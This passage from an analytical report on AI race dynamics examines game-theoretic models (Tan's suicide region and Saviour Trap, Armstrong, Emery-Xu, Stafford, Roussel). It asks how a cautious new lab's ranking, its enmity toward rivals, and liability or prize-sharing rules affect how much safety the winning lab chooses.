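Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. Bova and his co-authors repeat a warning by O'Keefe and colleagues that a lab with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. If rivals expect that, the pledge does not reduce their fear of losing. The pledge also has to cover what the labs are competing for. Money is easy to divide, but a founder who wants to decide how the world uses AI, or a state that wants military superiority, would still mind losing even if the winner gave its profits away.

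A large pledge may also deter investors, who fund a new lab hoping to share in its winnings. Bova and his co-authors reply that a windfall is unlikely, so a lab that signs gives up little of its expected revenue. This argument is less persuasive for a start-up whose investors are betting on a windfall.

### Whether the caution survives

The main objection to relying on a private entrant is that its need for money and customers may weaken its caution. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that, despite high valuations, the owners and managers of AI start-ups probably feel pressure both to keep their companies alive and to dominate the market. Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid this problem by promising a business model "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", but Hetzner (2024) reported that the company's launch statement did not make clear how it would pay its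 bills or earn a return for its investors.

Anthropic has already loosened one commitment under competition. In February 2026, it released a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), the voluntary framework it uses to limit catastrophic risks from its models. The earlier policy committed the company to reducing those risks to acceptable levels whatever other labs did. In the new version, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

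This reasoning conflicts with the commitment result, in which rivals slow down in response to a slower firm. Anthropic evidently expected its own rivals not to slow down. It can still believe in a race to the top, since rivals may copy an easy practice that helps them recruit but refuse to match a delay that would set them back. In that case, though, Anthropic's example will do the least good where safety requires the greatest sacrifice.

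Besides competition, another reason for the change was that a strict promise can make a lab less candid about risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so would trigger very costly precautions or even a pause.

The labs respond to the objection by arguing that an entrant needs only to be safer than the labs it might beat, and that it can't help by losing. The accounting rule supports this up to a point. If the rivals' risk is 35%, a lab with a risk of 15% and a 30% chance of winning leaves the total risk at 29%. If the lab accepted a risk of 20% to raise its chance of winning to 45%, the total would fall to about 28%. But if it accepted a risk of 25% for a 55% chance of winning, the total would rise to 29.5%. Even the smaller increase in the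 lab's risk would leave the total above 29% if it provoked the rivals into raising their own risk from 35% to 37%.

A lab that reasons this way has to estimate how likely it is to win and how reckless its rivals are, and it has a commercial interest in overestimating both. Askell and Carlsmith concede that competition and limited time shape Anthropic's efforts, and that a wiser, better coordinated civilisation would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

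Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. Anthropic's latest voluntary steps are modest. It has said it will delay a training run by six weeks, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland expects that such a wait, if kept up throughout the takeoff, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay full automation by about two months.

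## The view that a cautious entrant becomes another racer

A lab that thinks its rivals are dangerous has two reasons to get ahead of them. Like any lab, it wants the prize. It also wants to stop a less careful lab from winning, and the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it wants this. So the belief that leads people to found a cautious lab can also make that lab hurry.

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) puts this argument into a formal model. The players are two states, and Tan has the United States and China in mind. Tan also applies the reasoning to the heads of AI companies, and the mathematics works for any two competitors.

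### How the shared danger cancels

Two labs in identical positions each choose when to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. Suppose deployment lowers the leader's payoff by 10, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. A safe system adds 50 to the leader's payoff and nothing to the follower's. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe that lowers each lab's payoff by 200.

The leader expects to gain 40 from the technology, lose 40 from the danger, and lose another 10 by deploying, for a total of −10. The follower expects −40. Both labs would prefer that nobody deployed, since each would then get 0. But a lab that is sure its rival is about to deploy does better by going first, because it then expects −10 instead of −40.

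In general, let *V* be the value of the technology, *I* the cost of deployment, *D* each lab's loss in a catastrophe, and *s* the chance that the system is safe. The leader's payoff is

*sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*,

and the follower's is

−(1 − *s*)*D*.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a lab leads or follows, so it cancels when the lab compares the two. Leading is better than following whenever *V* is above *I*/*s*, which Tan calls the preemption threshold. The threshold is 12.5 in the example, and it would still be 12.5 if each lab lost two million in a catastrophe instead of 200.

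Leading can be better than following and still be a bad deal. The leader's own payoff is positive only if *V* is above

(*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*)/*s*,

which is 62.5 here. Tan calls this the survival threshold, and the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. Within it, each lab would rather lead than follow even though the leader expects a loss, much like the firms above the critical market size in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A planner who added the two labs' payoffs together would hold off until the technology was worth 112.5, because a catastrophe costs them 400 between them.

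If the winner takes everything, the region exists whenever a catastrophe would cost the labs something and the system might be unsafe. Its width is (1 − *s*)*D*/*s*, so doubling the cost of a catastrophe doubles the width, from 50 to 100. Tan also allows the follower a share *q* of the value. The preemption threshold is then *I*/((1 − 2*q*)*s*), and the survival threshold is (*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*)/((1 − *q*)*s*). For the region to exist, *q* must be below one half and the cost of a catastrophe must satisfy

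*D* > *qI*/((1 − 2*q*)(1 − *s*)).

This condition follows from the two thresholds. The version in Tan's second proposition still contains *V*, which should have dropped out.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the harm from a nuclear war counts fully against striking. In the AGI race, refraining offers no such protection. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which presents the argument to general readers, compares AGI to a product with a 50% chance of exploding. Nobody would build it in a normal market, but a state might if the alternative was certain defeat.

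### The Saviour Trap

So far the labs have been equally safe. Now suppose a lab believes that its own system is safe with probability *s* and its rival's with a lower probability, *r*. With the winner taking everything, its gain from leading instead of following is

*sV* − *I* + *D*(*s* − *r*).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the expected loss that the lab thinks it would prevent by deploying its own system before its rival can deploy a worse one. The cost of a catastrophe no longer cancels, but it now counts in favour of deploying. The preemption threshold falls to

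(*I* − *D*(*s* − *r*))/*s*.

The next table uses the earlier numbers, with the lab's own danger at 20%, and varies only what the lab believes about its rival. The first row is the case without a premium.

| Believed danger from the rival | Payoff from following | Gain from leading, at a value of 50 | Preemption threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −40 | 30 | 12.5 |
| 23% | −46 | 36 | 5 |
| 40% | −80 | 70 | below zero |

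A difference of three percentage points more than halves the threshold. A lab that puts its rival's danger at 40% would rather deploy a worthless system than be beaten. The threshold also falls as the lab assigns more harm to a catastrophe. If the lab puts its rival's danger at 23%, raising that harm from 200 to 300 lowers the threshold from 5 to 1.25. The labs most worried about catastrophe are therefore under the most pressure to deploy, which Tan calls the Saviour Trap.

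Tan cites three heads of AI companies as evidence that people reason this way. Amodei has argued for keeping Anthropic at the frontier, Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has defended American leadership in AGI as a hedge against authoritarian governments. These are public justifications, and all three might have raced without them. But they show that different labs can easily make the same argument about one another.

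### Whether the labs could wait instead

Tan compares leading with following. A lab that expected its rival to wait would compare leading with a world in which nobody deploys. If both labs deploy at once and each is equally likely to be first, the example gives these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −40, −10 |
| **A deploys** | −10, −40 | −25, −25 |

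This is a trust game. If labs choose only once, mutual restraint can hold in the suicide region and only there, because a lab in that region would be worse off deploying alone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches the same condition in a similar model. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint is stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%. The harm from losing the race doesn't change this threshold, but it does affect how much a lab risks by trusting its rival.

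The race can still start if the labs expect the technology to become so valuable that one of them will eventually deploy anyway. Just before that point, each lab would do better to deploy first than to risk being beaten. If both know this, each has a reason to deploy a little earlier, and repeating this reasoning takes them back step by step to a value of 12.5. At that value, the leader and the follower both expect −40, so competition has removed the advantage of being first. This argument assumes that the labs follow the reasoning all the way back and can't make a binding agreement.

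*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose their pace at the start, before either is close to AGI. Suppose that the first to get there receives 100 and the other 20, that a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of being first, and that if either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. Against a careful rival, accelerating changes a country's expected payoff from 60 to 80 − *c*, so mutual restraint is stable if *c* is above 20. Against an accelerating rival, it raises the payoff from 40 − *c* to 60 − *c*, a gain of 20 however large *c* is, because the country loses *c* whether or not it accelerates too.

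The severity of a catastrophe can affect a state's choice even when its rival races. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does there is no catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest where racing carries a 15% danger, the result depends on the level of technological uncertainty. At the higher of the two levels they plot, their formulas make pausing the better reply to a paused rival if a catastrophe is at least 0.76 times as bad as a safe win is good, and to a racing rival if it is at least 2.2 times as bad. At the lower level, where a small lead matters more, these thresholds rise to 1.6 and 8.9. Tan's result is the extreme case, in which a lab that waits has no chance of winning.

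### What would weaken the incentive

Tan proposes to make the leader pay for danger in a way that the follower does not. A lab would post money in a catastrophe bond or an escrow account before deploying, because nobody could collect from the lab after a true catastrophe. In the example, a liability of 50 raises the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 25. A liability of 400, twice each lab's own loss, raises it to 112.5, the level at which the planner would deploy. Tan calls this the double liability rule and admits that no company or state could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. But smaller sums would still delay deployment, and the full rule could apply to accidents that the world would survive.

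In Tan's formula, a lab pays the liability only if its system turns out to be unsafe. The proposal is stricter, since a lab would forfeit its deposit for deploying without independent safety certification, even if the system turned out to be safe. The deposit could therefore be much smaller, because losing 80 for certain deters a risk-neutral lab as much as a 20% chance of losing 400.

The other proposal is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause. If the follower received 30% of the value, the preemption threshold would rise to about 31, and at 44% it would reach the planner's 112.5. The share needed to match the planner's threshold grows with the damage from a catastrophe but never exceeds one half, because at one half the leader and the follower receive equal prizes.

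Tan derives both remedies for labs that are equally safe. They work less well on a lab that wants to save the world from its rival, because removing the profit from a race does not remove the saviour premium. With a liability of 400, the lab that puts its rival's danger at 40% would deploy at a value of 62.5, well before the planner would. With an equal split of a prize worth 50, it would still gain 35 by going first.

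Tan argues that a lesser disaster would not frighten the labs into slowing down unless it led governments to impose liability or sharing. The labs might learn from it that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but this would not change the preemption threshold, except to lower it for a lab that thinks itself the safer one.

This conclusion is too strong if a disaster also changes other beliefs. Suppose a lab that had put its own system's chance of being safe at 80% came to put both its own and its rival's at 50%. Its threshold would then be 20 instead of 12.5. A lab that had the accident itself might also stop believing that it was safer than its rival. Where mutual restraint is possible, as in the model of Abraham and colleagues, greater fear of catastrophe can make restraint stable. Tan's result holds best for labs that are already certain somebody will deploy.

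### Racing against one's own aims

Tan assumes that both labs learn about safety at the same fixed speed. The chance that a system is safe after research time *τ* is 1 − exp(−*λτ*), where *λ* is the speed of learning. In practice labs choose how much to invest in safety, and Tan notes that different choices could produce the difference in safety behind the Saviour Trap. The model also has only two players, who would suffer equally from a catastrophe. Tan expects the cancellation to hold with more players, since each would still bear the loss whoever caused it, but leaves that case for later work.

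Even with fixed learning, faster development raises the danger in Tan's formula. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to work with the systems at each level of capability. In the formula, halving the research time raises a danger of 4% to 20%. A lab with a danger of 4% would be four times as safe as a rival with a danger of 16%, but it would become the more dangerous of the two if it had to double its speed to win.

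The argument is against the view that racing serves a country's own interest, but much of it also applies to a cautious lab. Many safety methods help only a developer that is able to stop. A test that reveals a dangerous system achieves little if the lab can't hold the system back. Making AI do what its developers intend would also leave other dangers in place, including deliberate misuse, a preventive war by a country that fears losing, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Dealing with these takes laws and international agreements, which technical progress can't speed up much.

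The winner may also gain less than it hoped. Rivals could steal the leading system or sabotage the project, and a lead of one step might not bring lasting control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. This is a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of an American victory, who fears that superintelligence could make a foreign dictatorship permanent. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player.

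Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up their case by revising a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a racer 0. They cut mutual racing to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race, but with that change alone, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. They also cut racing alone to 3 and raise mutual restraint to 5, which makes restraint the better choice if the rival also holds back. So their conclusion depends on victory being worth less than racers think and on cooperation being possible, as well as on racing being dangerous.

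In their final table, a country whose rival races still gets a payoff of 1 if it races and 0 if it holds back. They take no position on what to do against a rival that is certain to race, because they think no such rival exists. They argue that holding back makes a rival less likely to race, and that racing may provoke a rival into becoming the opponent the country feared. In 2025 they doubted that a race to AGI had begun, citing low government investment and the movement of researchers between leading labs and countries. That evidence can go out of date quickly, but their point about provoking rivals would still apply to a race already under way, since a rival can always speed up further.

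### When moving first is the lesser risk

A cautious lab can reply that its belief about its rivals may be true. If a more dangerous lab is about to deploy, deploying first lowers the risk, even if no deployment at all would be better for the world. Tan's saviour premium is then a real benefit, even if it is called a trap. This reply depends on what the rival would otherwise have done.

Suppose a lab's system carries a 20% risk now and would carry 10% after another year of research, while its rival's carries 30% now and would carry 15% in a year. If the rival is about to deploy, the lab lowers the risk from 30% to 20% by deploying first. If the rival would have waited a year, the lab's early deployment is a mistake, because the risk would then have been at most 15%, whichever lab won. If the two labs would be equally likely to win after a year's wait, deploying now lowers the risk only when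 the chance that the rival is about to deploy is above 43%.

The lab also has to be right about how safe the rival is. If the rival were in fact exactly as safe as the lab, deploying now could never lower the danger, however impatient the rival was.

When both labs hold the same accurate beliefs, the premium can even delay deployment. If both labs in Tan's example agree that A's danger is 20% and B's is 23%, B would rather be beaten by A than go first until the technology is worth about 21. A knows this, so it can safely wait until the value is almost 21, compared with 12.5 when the labs are equally safe. But if each lab believes that it is the one with the 20% danger, each would rather lead than follow once the technology is worth 5. The rivals that a cautious lab fears most are probably the least likely to agree that they are dangerous, or to hold back if they do agree.

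Every lab can believe that it is the safest, though at most one can be right. Staff know their own lab's precautions in detail but see mostly the failures of other labs. Tan connects this problem to the unilateralist's curse, described by Bostrom and colleagues in 2016. When several well-meaning actors can each take a risky step alone, the one whose judgement is most mistaken may take it on everyone's behalf. If each lab had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it must deploy, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be 19% with two labs, 27% with three and 41% with five.

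A new lab adds one more judgement that could be wrong, however sincere its founders are. Outside audits of all the labs could correct some of these mistakes, and Tan favours them, along with monitoring of computing power. But if monitoring showed that a rival was about to deploy, a lab that expected to lose might launch an unsafe system first.

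## Whether it matters where the entrant ranks

In several models, where a new lab ranks in the race matters at least as much as its values. The clearest example is the public-information case of the 2013 model, where the leader's safety depends on how close its nearest rival is. Armstrong and colleagues solved that case only for labs with equal enmity. The extension below, which is this report's own calculation, lets enmity differ between labs.

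### When labs differ in enmity

With equal enmity, the leader can be sure of beating a follower at any safety level up to *Δ*/*e*. The same reasoning works for each follower separately. If lab *j* is *Δj* behind the leader in capability and has an enmity of *ej*, it gives way as long as the leader's safety level is no more than *Δj*/*ej*. The leader has to hold off every follower at once, so the highest safety level at which it can be sure of winning is

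*s* = the smallest *Δj*/*ej* among all the followers,

or 1 if that number is above 1.

A new follower adds a ratio to the list, which can't raise the minimum. So an entrant that does not lead can only lower the winner's safety or leave it unchanged, however cautious the entrant is. The leader's own enmity does not appear in the formula, because any leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so an entrant's values matter in this model only if it follows. When the entrant leads, its safety depends on how far ahead it is and how much its rivals mind losing to it.

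If two existing labs have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and each has an enmity of 1, the gap between them is 0.4 and the winner's safety is also 0.4. An entrant with a capability of 0.7 and the same enmity halves the gap, and the winner's safety falls to 0.2. If the entrant's enmity is 0.5 or lower, the winner's safety stays at 0.4, because the entrant's gap from the leader divided by its enmity is at least 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, the same ratio as for the lab already in second place. A cautious follower can therefore be harmless, but it has to be more cautious the closer it is to the leader. At a capability of 0.85, the entrant would need an enmity of 0.125 or less to do no harm.

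An entrant that takes the lead raises the winner's safety only if it leads by more than the old leader did, which in this example takes a capability above 1.3. With a capability of 1.5, it would lead by 0.6 and raise safety from 0.4 to 0.6. With a capability of 1.0, it would lead by only 0.1, and safety would fall to 0.1.

The founders of a lab that would lead narrowly might do better by their own values to stay out. Suppose their enmity is 0.5 and their capability would be 1.0. If they stay out, the existing leader wins with a safety level of 0.4, an outcome worth 0.2 to them. If they enter, they win with a safety level of 0.1, which is worth only 0.1. Entering and then holding back wouldn't solve this. If the old leader stayed at 0.4, the founders could beat it with a safety level of almost 0.5 and would want to, so the old leader, expecting that, cuts its safety first.

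A lab that rises from last place to first passes through a range of capability where it lowers safety. With an enmity of 1, the entrant is harmless up to a capability of 0.5, lowers safety between 0.5 and 1.3, and raises it above 1.3. Labs in this model choose their safety once, so only the final ranking matters, but founders can't be sure how high their lab will rank. A breakaway lab may also weaken the lab it leaves. If the founders' departure cut the leader's capability from 0.9 to 0.8 and their new lab reached 0.7, the winner's safety would be 0.1, compared with 0.2 if the leader had stayed at 0.9.

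A leading entrant could do better than these numbers if its rivals trusted it. If the two existing labs minded its victory less than each other's, and their enmity towards it were 0.6, a lead of 0.6 would be enough for full safety.

### An entrant that refuses to compromise

So far, the entrant has adjusted its safety to the competition. Suppose instead that it always chooses full safety. With a capability of 1.6, it then scores 0.6. The lab with a capability of 0.9 can beat that with a safety level just under 0.3, and it does, because an enmity of 1 makes losing worth nothing to it. That is lower than the winner's safety level of 0.4 before the entrant arrived. A flexible entrant with the same capability would have won with a safety level of 0.7.

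The uncompromising lab wins only if its capability is at least 1.9, when the lab at 0.9 can't outscore it even by taking no precautions. A flexible entrant that far ahead would also be fully safe, so refusing to compromise gains nothing in that case.

| Entrant's capability | Winner's safety, flexible entrant | Winner's safety, uncompromising entrant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
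| 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 1 |

Below a capability of 1.3, the uncompromising lab is the better of the two, because its score is too low to threaten any other lab. It does the most harm when it is almost capable enough to win. The width of that range depends on the other labs' enmity. If their enmity were 0.5, the uncompromising lab would win at a capability of 1.4 or higher, because the lab at 0.9 would rather lose to a fully safe rival than win with a safety level below one half.

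### When luck also counts

These results assume that the lab with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this assumption with the difference form of the contest success function in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* version of their paper. A lab whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's then wins 73% of the time at a decisiveness (*m*) of 10, and 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 5.

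Luck limits how much a lab gains from a small cut in safety. If one of two labs with equal scores cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 2.5 percentage points at a decisiveness of 10 and about 1.25 points at 5. Without luck, the same cut would raise its chance from 50% to 100%. This is why two equally capable labs drop all their precautions in the 2013 model but not in this one. The equations of Emery-Xu and his co-authors imply that each lab chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1, which is full safety. With an enmity of 1, the level is 0.2 at a decisiveness of 10, 0.4 at 5, and 1 at 2 or below.

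The paper's model has only two players, but the formula extends to three. The next table applies the extended formula to the example above, with every enmity set to 1, and gives the winner's average safety. These figures, too, come from an extension and are not in the paper.

| Entrant | No luck | Decisiveness 10 | Decisiveness 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Capability 0.7, flexible | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
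| Capability 1.6, flexible | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Capability 1.6, uncompromising | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The entrant's rank still matters when luck affects who wins. The entrant in the middle lowers safety in every column, and the flexible one in front raises it. Luck most changes the effect of the uncompromising entrant. It does harm when the best score always wins, but at a decisiveness of 5 it does more good than a flexible lab with the same capability. Its rivals can no longer be sure of beating it by cutting corners, so it wins 36% of the time at a decisiveness of 10 and 49% at 5, and there is no danger when it wins. Whether a safety-focused lab should promise never to compromise therefore depends a good deal on how much luck there is in the race.

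Luck makes some races less safe. With no entrant, the race between the two existing labs is slightly less safe at a decisiveness of 10 than with no luck. This is because luck lets the weaker lab win about a quarter of the time, and that lab takes few precautions (its safety level is 0.13).

### What rivals know about the ranking

In the 2013 model, making labs' capabilities public can make a race more dangerous, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it usually makes the race safer once luck plays a reasonable part. Labs cut safety to get in front when they learn that they are close together. They compete less if they learn that they are far apart, because the follower has little to gain from cutting corners and the leader has little need to.

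Luck weakens the second effect quickly. In the no-luck equilibrium, the follower's score is level with the leader's, so even a little luck makes the result uncertain. Small cuts in safety then gain a lab less, and both labs become more careful. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak labs that don't know whether their rival is also weak. The two labs' scores are usually further apart in this case, so a little luck barely changes either lab's chances or choices. As decisiveness falls, risk therefore drops faster when information is public than when it is private.

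In the example that Emery-Xu and his co-authors plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, the two kinds of race are equally dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 in score wins about 65% of the time. Above that level, the older result that secrecy is safer still holds, provided that enmity is high and capability matters enough compared with risk-taking. Decisiveness can rise during a race, and they think it did in the race for the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments knew much better what was required, and they moved faster and more secretly.

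An entrant's openness about its capability can therefore reduce or increase the harm it does. A new lab that is far behind does less harm if its rivals know its capability, but one that is close behind in a decisive race does less harm if they don't know.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the four combinations of gap and information with historical races. The missile race of the late 1950s is their case of a country that believes it is behind but can't see its rival's true position. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than a thousand. The space race is their case of two rivals that can see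 they are close. President Eisenhower had chosen not to hurry the American satellite programme, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States sped up, failed in a launch that December and succeeded in January.

There was less racing in the other two cases. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its rivals, and most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have not tried to catch up. These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because there is only one for each combination and they were chosen afterwards. The missile case is also at least as much about the number of weapons as about the safety of a new technology.

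### When the losers' safety counts

In the models discussed so far, a trailing entrant affects the danger only through its effect on the leader. In the model by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, the loser's precautions also affect the danger directly. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is *γs*(winner) + (1 − *γ*)*s*(loser), where *γ*, the winner's share of responsibility, lies between 1/2 and 1.

In the no-information case, this change multiplies the labs' safety by *γ* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *e*), unless the maximum safety level was already limiting it. With an enmity of 0.9 and equal responsibility, the multiplier is 0.55, so a safety level of 0.6 falls to 0.33. Labs take fewer precautions because part of the benefit now goes to a rival that wins.

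When each lab knows only its own capability, the weakest labs can become more careful, which leaves moderately strong labs as the most dangerous. Moderately strong labs win more often than weak ones, so the race as a whole gets riskier.

In this version, a cautious follower can help because its own safety raises the weighted average. But that benefit depends on averaging, and it disappears if the dangers of separate labs add up instead.

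### Laggards that gamble

In the 2013 model, close races are the most dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show that a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a close one. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A deployment can win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster for both states. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, it can deploy safely and is sure to succeed if it gets the chance.

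A simpler calculation shows why a state that is behind might not wait. Suppose the laggard will lose unless it deploys now. A disaster is worth −1, losing is worth −*e* and winning is worth 0. If deployment wins with probability *w* and causes a disaster with probability *d*, it is better than losing when

*e* > *d*/(*w* + *d*).

If both probabilities are 10%, the laggard gambles when its enmity is above 0.5. If it is so far behind that *w* is 1%, it gambles only when its enmity is above about 0.91, so most laggards in that position would give up.

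Now suppose the laggard catches up. It can build something as effective as before but understands it much better, so the chance of disaster falls from 10% to 1% and the chance of winning rises from 10% to 19%. Deployment is now worth the risk at any enmity above 0.05. Catching up reduces the danger from a state with an enmity of 0.8, which would have deployed even while behind, from 10% to 1%. But it increases the danger from a state with an enmity of 0.3, which would have waited while behind, from zero to 1%.

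The full model shows the same pattern over a range of settings. The result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's less advanced technology settles the race one way or the other. If this product is very low, neither state takes any risk. At middling values, the laggard waits until it draws level, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. At high values, a capable laggard deploys before it is ready, so a gap is more dangerous. The leader may then deploy earlier too, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency in human players.

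In the extended 2013 model, a large lead lets the new lab be safe. The model of Stafford and his co-authors complicates the case for an entrant that leads. In it, the new leader may turn an existing lab into a capable, frustrated laggard, which is the most dangerous kind of competitor. A cautious entrant that starts behind is less of a worry in this model, because its low enmity makes it willing to wait.

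The authors also calculate examples with three racers. When enmity is low or the laggards' technology is poor, one leader and two laggards make the safest race. When enmity is high and the laggards' technology is good, a three-way tie is safest. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be the safest combination. These examples compare positions among three racers, so they don't show whether the third racer should have joined. The authors suspect that extra competitors would make close races riskier, because each racer would be less likely to win by waiting for a safe version.

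All of these comparisons use the safest equilibrium when there is more than one, so they show the least danger a race must involve. The danger could be greater if the players failed to coordinate. The paper does not recommend closing or widening gaps as a general policy. It suggests that reducing enmity may work better, and in its model doing so never raises the danger.

### Whether a leader would stop by itself

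A player's rank also affects whether it would choose to stop. In Roussel and colleagues' two-state model, a state that races towards superintelligence instead of pausing runs a 15% danger if it wins. Racing improves its position by 0.15, on the same scale as the capability gap, so a state with a lead of 0.2 would still be slightly ahead if it paused while its rival raced.

The next table, calculated from the formulas in the paper's appendix, shows how great the harm from a catastrophe must be before each state prefers to pause, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. It assumes that the winner takes everything.

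| Lead | Technological uncertainty | Leader pauses even if the other state races | Trailing state pauses if the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| None | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

A lead makes the leader much more willing to pause and the trailing state less willing. If uncertainty is 0.1, the lead is 0.2, and both states think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival races. Roussel and his co-authors call this outcome subversion. It is still safer than a race between the two, because the leader wins 62% of the time and those wins are safe, which makes the overall risk 5.7% instead of 15%. If both states put the ratio at five, both would pause.

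More uncertainty lowers every threshold in the table, because a state is less sure to gain by racing. This uncertainty measures how much luck affects which state wins. It equals 1 divided by decisiveness, so the values of 0.1 and 0.2 match the decisiveness of 10 and 5 used earlier. The paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formula one of the two states always wins.

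A smaller prize also favours stopping. If a rival's safe victory is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the trailing state's threshold in the second row falls from 3.6 to 2.2, and the leader's falls from 1.4 to about 0.6.

This model and the one by Stafford and his co-authors disagree about whether a state that is far behind will race. Here, the further a state falls behind, the more willing it is to race against a leader that has paused, and it never gives up. Its carelessness can cause a catastrophe only if it wins, so when its chance of winning is tiny, the danger it creates is tiny too. In Stafford's model, even a losing attempt can cause a disaster, so a state with almost no chance of winning has good reason not to try. Which model is right for a weak AI lab depends on whether the lab's systems could do great harm without being the most advanced.

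Fudenberg and Koh find a similar division of roles in a race that runs over time. In the equilibrium where restraint is possible, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, and only the leader slows down. The danger in their model depends only on the leader's position, so a cautious entrant in second place can't make the race safer by slowing down.

Roussel and his co-authors argue that people increasingly see a loss of control as very damaging, and they cite expert statements, new government institutes and opinion polls. In one poll, 61% of Americans said that AI posed risks to humanity. This evidence suggests that the perceived damage is rising, but we can't tell from it whether a government puts the damage at one, three or ten times the value of winning, and we need that ratio to apply the thresholds.

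### What it would take to place a real entrant

To place a real lab in these models, an observer would first have to measure its distance from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes three measures of this distance, which are the gap in capability, the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) and the catch-up time (how long the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped).

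How far behind a follower is can differ a lot from how long it would need to catch up. In Gan's scenario of two countries, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up. At the start it gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, but it runs out of ideas to copy as the gap closes. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. These figures are inputs and results of a scenario, not measurements. They rest on a judgement by the AI Futures Project, given in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that catching up would take about a year. The distinction also applies to labs. A new lab that mostly copies can get close to the leader, but it can't pass the leader that way.

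A lead in months also has to be compared with the safety tax, the time that precautions add. In the 2013 model, a gap of 1 equals the advantage from dropping every precaution. If dropping them all would save a rival a year, a six-month lead is a gap of 0.5, and with an enmity of 1 the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.5. If it would save three months, the gap is 2 and the leader can be fully safe. The same six months can therefore be a narrow lead or a commanding one, and a ranking of models by test scores doesn't show which it is.

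Enmity is harder to measure, because nearly every lab describes itself as responsible. A lab's willingness to make sacrifices would be better evidence than its statements. A lab that agreed to merge with a rival, or to pledge away its winnings, would probably mind losing less than one that refused. An observer would also need to know the existing labs' enmity, since it determines how safe a leading entrant can be.

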